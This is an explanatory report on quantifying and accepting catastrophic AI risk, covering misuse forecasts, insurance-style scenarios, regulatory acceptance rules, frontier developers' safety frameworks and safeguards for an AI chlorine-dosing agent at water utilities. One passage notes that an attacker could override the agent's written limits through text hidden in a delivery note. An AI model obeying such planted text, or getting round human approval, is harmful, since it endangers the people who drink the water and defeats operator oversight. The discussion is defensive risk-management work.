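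The reviewers' agreement is mildly reassuring, but their estimates were not independent, because they were responding to Righetti's analysis. The figures of 1.0% and 0.6% also depend on AI passing both thresholds. The 2025 laboratory trial found no increase of that size, so neither figure is an estimate of the present danger. The input with the least evidence is the share of capable people who would try. Righetti put it at about 0.3 in a million per year for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, but too few people have ever tried for anyone to check this closely.

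For its study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to directly estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

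AI had met the first condition by April 2025. If the experts had judged the test correctly, the overall risk should have been about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their own panel about a similar outbreak, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels contained different people and the questions differed slightly, but it suggests that people can say a test result would alarm them and then, once it arrives, decide that the test means less than they thought.

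*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which factors affect which others. A network for the water plant could have arrows from the sensor to both the limits and the staff, so the calculation would include their shared weakness. But the method needs many more numbers. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors, those factors have 1,024 possible combinations, and experts would have to judge most of them without data. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods.

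According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling and estimating systemic risks but does not specify which methods qualify, and researchers do not agree on which ones do. Two developers could therefore follow the code and produce very different figures for similar models.

### Borrowing from terrorism insurance

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Cyber insurance, by comparison, took about 20 years to mature.

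Terrorism presented a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes adapting to AI the method the US government now uses for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia, while malicious software disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates, and insurers estimate losses such as property damage and disability claims.

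Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. Estimated losses were more than $240 billion in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation.

In an AI version, insurers could estimate their losses if 30 water utilities under-treated their water during the same storm. Health insurers could estimate hospital bills, and commercial insurers the cost of closed restaurants and factories. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of this work would be familiar, because a contaminated water supply or a failed cloud provider causes similar losses whether or not AI was responsible. This is the proposal's main strength, since the size of a disaster is often easier to estimate than its probability.

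The terrorism exercise, as they describe it, requires insurers to estimate only what a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but insurers could do that only if the AI version also required them to estimate probabilities. Insured losses also leave out much of the harm to society, including most of the value of the lives lost. An AI disaster might spread across countries and industries in ways that a scenario set at fixed coordinates would not show.

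An earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) does include probabilities. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The paper's mathematical model supports keeping the two groups independent. One practical reason is that people who have spent months imagining a disaster may come to think it more likely than it is.

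The paper divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates can cover only the first two groups. Writing more scenarios shrinks the third group, but nobody can know how many disasters remain in it. Even if every estimate were correct, their sum would be only a minimum for the total risk.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

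In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways to justify a probability: past records, theory and personal judgement. Car insurers count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers combine the laws of physics with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Human extinction caused by AI has neither a record nor a reliable theory, so they argue that estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

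Those judgements vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. The participants had tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. This forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Such rare events hardly affect an overall score, so showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

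Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that restricting AI development burdens people who may reasonably reject the risk estimate behind it, and that a government owes those people a better explanation than a guess. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Extinction is the hardest catastrophe to estimate, and the objection is weaker for smaller ones. Cyberattacks and water contamination have happened before, and a utility can test several steps of its event tree. But the argument about track records applies to any rare event. The water utility will never learn from experience whether its true risk is 1 in 2,500 a year or 1 in 25,000. The objection also applies strongly to some inputs of the misuse models, such as how many capable people would attempt an attack.

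A utility that installs the agent has decided that the risk is low enough, even if it refuses to give a number. "Negligible" and "unlikely" are also estimates, and readers interpret such words very differently.

Many decisions do not require an accurate probability. Suppose mass harm at the water utility would cost society $500 million, and a second, independent sensor would prevent three-quarters of such events. If the yearly probability of mass harm is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 160, the sensor would save an average of about $9,000 to $2.3 million a year. Anywhere in that range, it is worth buying at $5,000 a year but not at $5 million. At $100,000 a year, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 1 in 3,750, and people who distrust the estimate can limit their debate to whether the probability is that high.

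*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a more formal version of this approach, called robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. The paper notes that the method's suitability for frontier AI is still largely untested. It also warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly where uncertainty is high and important harms are hard to price.

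Even a very uncertain estimate can have a firm upper bound. If the 30 utilities have together run the agent for 60 plant-years without mass harm, the yearly chance of such harm at a typical plant is probably below 3/60, or 1 in 20, as long as the years are independent and conditions stay the same. Sixty plant-years are too few to tell whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, but they rule out the most alarming claims. Similarly, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk without AI can plausibly be.

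A comparison between two estimates can be more reliable than either estimate, because some errors cancel out. If Righetti overestimated how many people want to start an epidemic, the estimates with and without AI would both be too high, but the ratio between them would change less. Errors about how much AI helps do not cancel out in this way. For example, the median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate in the laboratory trial, but AI made no detectable difference.

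Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a guess alone should not justify an expensive restriction. But their preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible would exclude some policies that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. If nobody can rule out a substantial risk, a government that rejects all such policies also relies on a judgement it cannot prove.

### When a number misleads

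Reporting a number does more harm than good when it hides what the analyst does not know. If the utility reported "0.04% a year" to its board without the range, the directors would probably treat it like a pump's measured failure rate. If a newspaper reported Righetti's 1.0% without its condition, readers would mistake a forecast about hypothetical AI for an estimate of today's danger.

Estimates also go out of date, sometimes quickly. The cyber estimates for current AI describe the models of October 2025, and attackers now have better models. Attackers also respond to defences. If a utility protected its best-known weak point because an estimate ranked it first, attackers might target another, and the old probabilities would no longer apply.

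A qualitative judgement is better when analysts cannot describe the steps to a catastrophe, or when they would have to invent the inputs that determine the answer. It should still be specific, like the step-by-step pathways that Chin describes. Developers can also assess the factors behind a risk, although Baum warned that experts may disagree on how much each one matters.

Analysts can use broad bands instead of a precise figure or a verbal description. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that places each AI risk in one of several bands and records the assumptions behind the choice. A band such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year" is less likely to create false confidence than "1 in 2,500", and it is much clearer than "unlikely". Severity bands should extend to the largest possible losses, which the power company's five-point scale does not.

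Any probability given today for all 30 water utilities failing together would be mostly guesswork. The utilities could instead report that every plant uses the same agent, that one faulty sensor can defeat both the limits and the operator at each plant, and that nobody has tested the agent on a storm that affects several rivers at once. A regulator could act on those facts without knowing whether the yearly chance of a joint failure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

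## Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Even with an accurate estimate of a risk, people can disagree about whether society should accept it. Suppose an AI model is worth $200 billion a year to society and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, equal to about a third of annual US economic output. Its expected loss is $10 billion a year. One regulator might approve the model because its benefits are 20 times its expected loss, while another might reject it because they consider a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such a disaster too high whatever the benefits.

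The two regulators are using different acceptance rules. The table applies four common ones to this model:

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits must outweigh expected harm | Is $200 billion more than $10 billion? | Passes |
| Probability must stay under a fixed cap | Is the yearly chance below, say, one in a million? | Fails by a factor of 1,000 |
| Risk must be as low as reasonably practicable | Has the developer adopted every safeguard that is worth its cost? | Depends on the safeguards available |
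| Some outcomes or abilities are ruled out | Is the model's ability on a prohibited list? | Depends on the list |

### Weighing benefits against expected harm

The FRONTIER Act, the frontier AI bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the first rule. It defines mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable when it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the "probability and magnitude" of both. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would apply this standard to the largest developers.

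The standard is lenient when the benefits are large. A model worth $200 billion a year would pass if the yearly probability of the disaster were below 1 in 50. At a 1 in 50 chance every year, the probability of the disaster happening within 30 years would be about 45%.

Doubt about the probability can reverse the result. Suppose a regulator finds two groups of experts equally credible, but one puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 20. The average is about 1 in 39, which makes the expected loss $255 billion, and the model fails.

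The bill also does not specify a baseline for measuring the benefits. If people could get $195 billion of the $200 billion from an older model with almost no catastrophic risk, the new model would add only $5 billion in benefits, half its expected loss. A developer would prefer to count the full $200 billion. Its forecast of the benefits may also be optimistic, and outsiders have less information to challenge it with.

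Even if the figures are estimated honestly, the rule does not account for tail risk. A large economy could absorb a loss of $10 billion every year, but a single loss of $10 trillion might bankrupt insurers and leave the government unable to help enough. That would cause further harm, which the estimate could easily leave out.

### Capping the probability

Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. That is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*).

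Nuclear power and dam safety use yearly figures. The nuclear limits below come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with older industries. The dam figures are guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns hundreds of dams. Exceeding a guideline strengthens the case for repairs but does not automatically close the dam.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
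|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power, United States | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power, France | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Federal dams, United States | Failure of the dam | 1 in 10,000 per dam per year |
| Federal dams, United States | Deaths from failure | An average of one per dam every 1,000 years |

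The last limit gets stricter as the possible disaster gets larger. The yearly chance of a dam failing should be below 1 in 10,000 if the failure would kill ten people, and below 1 in a million if it would kill 1,000. The American nuclear limits also set a much lower maximum probability for a large radioactive release than for core damage, which may harm nobody outside the plant. By these standards, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster is extraordinarily high.

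A drafter also has to decide whether the cap applies to each model or to the whole industry. A hundred reactors that each just met the American limit for core damage would together average one such accident per century. Similarly, if a law capped each AI model's risk of catastrophe at one in a million a year and companies ran 1,000 models, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year. A cap on the whole industry would avoid this problem, but someone would have to divide the permitted risk among rival companies.

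The greatest difficulty is showing that an AI model meets the cap. Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, for which they have decades of records. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk. It acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

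A one-in-a-million cap on the risk of catastrophe could stop every powerful model, or encourage developers to produce figures that nobody can check. Supporters could reply that developers should not proceed unless they can show that a $10 trillion disaster is very unlikely. Nuclear operators already have to prove that their plants are safe. The supporters' argument is strong when the possible loss is enormous, but a regulator that accepts it should expect to reject some models that would have done no harm.

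### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits. According to Behrens and Özcan, operators must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is usually called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Each operator submits a safety case listing the hazards and explaining why it has done enough, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

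Suppose the developer of the $200 billion model could buy two safeguards:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of disaster | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| First | $2 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $8 billion |
| Second, added to the first | $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |

Under ALARP, the developer would have to adopt the first safeguard because it saves four times what it costs. A test that only weighed the model's benefits against its harms would not require the safeguard, since the model passes without it. The second safeguard costs five times what it saves, so the developer would probably call it disproportionate. The regulator might disagree, because British law lets an operator refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to what it saves.

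ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is attractive for AI because it requires developers to keep reducing risk as safeguards get better or cheaper, even if nobody knows the exact probability of disaster. Its main weakness is that it sets no upper limit on risk. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and no affordable safeguard existed, ALARP alone would let the developer run it. Even with a safeguard that cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, the risk would be 200 times a cap of one in a million. A regulator can fix this by setting a maximum risk and requiring ALARP below it.

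### Ruling some things out

A law can also prohibit something without weighing its benefits in each case. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats some of them worse as a result. For catastrophic risk, a government might forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons or ban models that can create a pandemic virus without human help.

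The case for a prohibition is strongest when the loss would be permanent. A country might recover from a $10 trillion disaster over several decades, but humanity could not recover from extinction, and no amount of yearly revenue seems enough to make up for it. But almost any activity has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so banning every activity that carries such a chance would forbid nearly everything. A workable prohibition therefore has to name an action or ability that inspectors can recognise.

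Prohibiting an ability can also mean losing its benefits, since defenders use the same hacking skills as attackers.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's policy had two levels for cyber abilities, the higher of which was "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

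By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, the company released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Here, the threshold required better safeguards but did not prohibit release. Whether that was enough depends on how well the safeguards work, which can't be determined from the label.

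### Who gains, who bears the loss and who decides

The first rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a model can pass even if it benefits some people at the expense of others. The $200 billion might go mostly to customers and shareholders in rich countries, while the disaster might kill people who had never used the model. A fund for victims could fall far short of the loss, and it could not compensate those who died. If those who benefit paid in $10 billion a year and the disaster came in the fifth year, the fund would hold about $50 billion towards a loss of $10 trillion.

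A cap on risk protects people more evenly because nobody can raise it by pointing to larger profits. It can still be unfair if one community faces risks from several sources, each just below its own cap. People who lose a model's benefits also matter. If a regulator rejected a model that would have found new medicines, some patients could die, although nobody could identify those patients.

Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should face. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies then have to show that they meet it. AI companies mostly set the acceptable level themselves. Older industries also began without strict rules. The United States adopted safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several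 major failures, including the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho.

A few people usually make these decisions at a company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the assessment if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. These checks are useful, but nobody in the process represents people who don't use the product but could be harmed by it.

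Governments have interests of their own, including tax revenue and military advantage. They may also give less weight to foreigners' interests, even though an AI disaster could easily cross borders. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whose benefits count or whether benefits to Americans can justify risks to people elsewhere. An elected legislature is still better suited to set the limit than a company's board, because voters can remove legislators and the same limit can apply to every developer.

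### What the companies' own rules require

Most AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, instead of a maximum probability of disaster. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found that such thresholds were common. Companies use them because a developer can test a model's abilities before release but cannot count the people who will try to misuse it or observe how often they succeed.

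The leading companies define their thresholds for biological weapons in similar ways, though they measure the model's help against different baselines. The Google threshold is as Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, summarised it:

| Policy | Ability that triggers the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon with effects at least as bad as COVID-19 | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
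| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

None of these baselines is the previous model, so a large total increase in risk cannot go unnoticed just because it built up through small improvements. Anthropic also has a lower threshold, which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain existing types of weapon and use them.

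Google's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm, but it gives no figure for how much harm is too much. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, and "alert" thresholds for models that may soon reach a critical level. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the policy improved with these changes but still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

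OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defined a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the warning about Astra, OpenAI announced it was rewriting this policy (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

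Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with plans for itself and separate, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

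Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If one withdraws, the total risk falls from about 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, but it could rise if customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards.

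This is a reasonable concern, but every developer could use the same argument, and then nobody would stop even if all five would prefer a general pause. Anthropic has tried to limit this problem by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. It also promises to delay development of highly capable models when necessary if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained their own risks. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Its reasoning therefore supports a common limit set by someone other than the companies.

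### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more explanation than most early company policies gave. For each of the four main systemic risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They may add estimates of risk or other measures, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

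The code does not set a maximum probability of disaster. Two developers can choose different tiers and margins and both comply if they justify their choices. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable and estimating when future models will reach higher tiers. Each company must still decide how much risk it will accept, which is the most important part of the template to fill in.

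OpenAI's governance framework sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having reached it. After adding safeguards, the company considers the size and probability of the remaining harm and does not deploy the model if that risk is above an acceptable level. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong.

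These commitments are useful, particularly the decision to treat serious uncertainty as a reason for caution. But the framework sets no limit on the acceptable probability of, for example, 1,000 deaths. An outsider could check that OpenAI had followed its process without knowing whether it had accepted a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 1 million chance of this happening.

### How company policies compare with older standards

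In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for risk management, including ISO 31000 and a standard for medical devices. The standards base the decision to accept a risk on its likelihood and consequences, but the company policies often moved straight from a model's ability to a safeguard and were only implicitly connected to risk.

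The policies rarely explained why a threshold was at one level rather than another. Anthropic's policy was among the clearest, because the company had loosely modelled its safety levels on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Levels with the same name also did not necessarily represent equal danger. A "High" rating for biology and a "High" rating for cyber abilities might trigger similar safeguards even if one involved a much greater expected loss.

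Ziosi and colleagues recommended that future standards for frontier AI connect each threshold to severity and likelihood, justify it, and make the levels comparable. They also wanted developers to assess the risk remaining after safeguards, as some already did. Under its policy, for example, Microsoft considered whether a model's marginal benefits outweighed its residual risk, a test much like the first acceptance rule.

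The comparison also found advantages in the company policies. International standards are often abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Google published four editions of its framework in 23 months, according to Rijo. Company policies include practices that general standards rarely mention, such as running quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability and investigating more fully if those signs appear.

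Later policies have answered some of the criticism. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must discuss the absolute risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Google DeepMind (2025) says its process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These changes make the companies' reasoning easier to examine, but neither has published a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe.

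### Measuring ability and judging risk

The strongest argument for capability thresholds is that they allow a quick response. OpenAI began strengthening its security within days of the tests that raised concern about Astra. If it had first needed an agreed estimate of how many criminals would misuse the model and how much damage they would do, it might have waited months. Outside experts can also repeat a capability test more easily than they can check a guess about criminals' intentions.

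Abilities are harder to measure than this suggests. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of such automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI likewise makes its final decisions by "holistic judgment", because test results alone cannot establish that a model has reached a threshold.

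A capability threshold also does not measure how much risk a company is taking. Suppose one user in a billion would use one of a model's abilities to cause a disaster in a given year. The yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 if the developer gives the model to 10,000 people, and about 1 in 10 if it gives the same model to 100 million.

A framework can use both types of threshold by working backwards from a limit on risk. Suppose lawmakers allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a model will help someone carry out a successful biological attack. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the model helps fully. Without safeguards, the risk would be 1 in 100 a year, so safeguards must stop all but 1 in 1,000 attempts. Testers could support a claim that the safeguards meet this requirement with about 3,000 realistic, independent attempts to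 get past them, all of which failed.

The answer depends on the estimate of ten attempts. If there were 100, the safeguards would have to be ten times as effective. But the calculation gives the developer a specific target, and critics can see which assumption to challenge. That is better than a capability threshold whose safeguards have no stated connection to the number of people who might die.

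Capability thresholds can miss infrastructure risks that come from a system lacking an ability. For example, a test for dangerous abilities would not detect that a grid controller misreads iced sensors. The operator has to judge the risk of such failures directly.

The water utility, for example, could apply ALARP to its proposed second sensor. At the central estimate of the risk, the sensor would save an average of $150,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 a year, ALARP requires the utility to buy it, even if the dosing agent's benefits outweigh its risks without the sensor.

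## Choosing safeguards for developers and infrastructure operators

A second chlorine sensor may be worth its cost at the water utility, but the utility cannot put every available safeguard in place itself, because some, such as retraining the foundation model behind its dosing agent, are outside its control. The model's developer cannot fit a valve at the plant and may not know that the plant uses its model, because a separate supplier built and sold the agent.

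### What each company must tell the others

The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues assigns each task to whoever is best placed to do it, and this rule applies to safeguards as well as to finding risks. The developer therefore protects the model from theft, and the utility maintains the pumps. Many other tasks need knowledge from both. For example, setting a safe limit on the chlorine dose requires knowing how the model behaves when a sensor fails and how quickly dirty river water uses up chlorine.

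Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by America's CISA and Australia's ASD's ACSC, advise operators to get this information through their contracts. Their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* recommends that suppliers explain which AI features a product has and where its models run. It also recommends that suppliers warn customers if they find the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions.

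NIST is planning a critical-infrastructure profile, or adapted version, of its AI framework (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). The profile would help operators choose risk practices and then state their requirements in a form that developers can act on. NIST's *Concept Note* page, dated April 2026, offers a mailing list but no draft of the profile. The draft that NIST released in December is of a different document, the successor to the general framework.

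For the water utility, the exchange might look like this:

| From the developer or supplier to the utility | From the utility to the supplier or developer |
|---|---|
| Which model the agent uses, where it runs and what it connects to | What the agent controls, and what happens if it is wrong |
| Which conditions the tests covered, and where the model did badly | Local conditions the tests may have missed, such as sewage after a storm |
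| Notice of a new model version before it takes control | How quickly the agent has to respond |
| New evidence of bad advice or wrong actions | Near misses and strange commands |
| How to switch off the AI features | How the plant will run without them |

The utility should limit what it shares with a supplier. The nine agencies warn that network diagrams and equipment lists are valuable to attackers for years, so it is safer to tell the supplier what the agent must do than to send it the plant's plans.

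A small utility may also struggle to get such a contract. A supplier can insist on its standard terms with one customer, but it would find it harder to refuse 30 customers acting together, or a regulator. The division of duties during emergencies is also unsettled. After a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, operators and users among the issues that still need clarifying.

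### Limits on what the AI may command

Giving the agent less authority is often the cheapest safeguard. The nine agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because these models can invent plausible data. The utility's design goes against this advice because its dosing agent uses a large language model to decide how much disinfectant a city gets.

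CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest first asking whether an established technology would meet the need. In water treatment, ordinary controllers have adjusted chlorine doses for decades, and an AI agent may add little except a saving on chemicals.

If the utility still wants the agent, it could let the agent change the dose by up to 10% on its own and require an operator to approve anything larger. This would be better than requiring approval for every dose, because the agent makes 144 decisions a day and an operator would soon stop studying them. If 2% of those decisions exceeded the limit, the operator would have about three a day to consider.

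Under this rule, the agent could still make seven 10% cuts in a row, more than halving the dose in about an hour without anyone's approval, so the utility also needs a limit on the total change. Limits on commands can't catch a failure to issue one, such as when sewage enters the river and the agent leaves the dose unchanged.

The limits also belong in the plant's own control equipment. If the model receives them only as written instructions, it may misapply them, or an attacker may override them with text hidden in a delivery note. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes a planned set of controls that would let assessors test whether anyone can bypass human approval. Pilot assessments are due in the first half of 2027.

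### A fallback that works without the AI

The plant needs a backup in case the agent fails to act. Sheh and Stanley's list of features for trustworthy systems includes a deterministic fail-safe controller, which always responds to the same inputs in the same way. At the water plant, this could be a simple device that raises the chlorine to a fixed, safe dose whenever readings leave a set range. It should measure dirt at the river intake as well as chlorine at the outlet, because the effects of a storm take two hours to show up at the outlet. It needs its own sensors and power supply, or one fault could disable both the agent and the controller.

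Besides buying the equipment, the utility has to deal with false alarms. Suppose the controller wrongly intervenes in one of every 1,000 decisions. The agent makes about 52,600 decisions a year, so staff would see about 53 false alarms a year and only four real ones. After a few months, they might well switch the controller off. Requiring two matching readings ten minutes apart would remove many of the false alarms but delay the response by ten minutes.

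Sheh and Stanley also want AI systems to degrade gracefully, which means losing performance in steps and alerting people instead of failing all at once. For example, when two sensors disagree, the agent could stop trying to save chlorine, hold a higher fixed dose and call the operator.

The last fallback is to run the plant by hand. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. These are respondents' own estimates, and those who have never tried manual operation may be too optimistic. Repairing or replacing a faulty agent could easily take longer than two days.

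Manual operation is expensive because it needs extra trained staff. If it takes three people per shift instead of the usual one, a plant running three shifts a day needs six more people each day. The nine agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as different sensors or their own senses. Staff also need to practice manual operation, and a drill on a calm day with the agent's screen still working would be weak evidence that they could run the plant without it.

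Even well-trained staff may be too few if every plant needs them at once. Utilities often lend each other crews after a disaster, but if all 30 agents failed in the same storm, no utility would have anyone to spare.

### Introducing the agent in stages

The nine agencies advise operators to start on test equipment, move to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then try the AI in the working plant. There, the utility could first let the agent calculate doses without controlling the pumps, and compare those doses with the old controller's. It could then let the agent control one of the plant's treatment lines. Each stage delays the savings, and the utility has to maintain two systems in the meantime.

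A trial can still miss the conditions that matter. If a dangerous storm comes once every two years on average, a six-month trial has a 78% chance of not including one. The utility can replay past storms in a simulator and keep tight limits on the agent until it has handled a real storm.

Releasing updates in stages can also protect the utilities from a shared fault. The supplier could send each new version to three plants a month before the other 27, so a fault that appeared within that month would affect three cities instead of 30. A month would be too short to catch a defect like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, which had been dormant since July.

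### Different suppliers and separate networks

Using several suppliers limits how many plants one defect can reach. Suppose each supplier's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a defect that makes all its plants fail together:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that some plants fail together | Plants affected | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all 30 plants | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
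| Three suppliers with ten plants each | About 3 in 1,000 | Usually 10 | 0.03 |

Using different systems in different cities makes joint failures more frequent but smaller, and leaves the average number of cities affected unchanged. This is worthwhile if neighbouring cities could send enough water and engineers to ten cities but not to 30. The drawbacks include smaller, more expensive orders and staff having to learn a new system whenever they change jobs.

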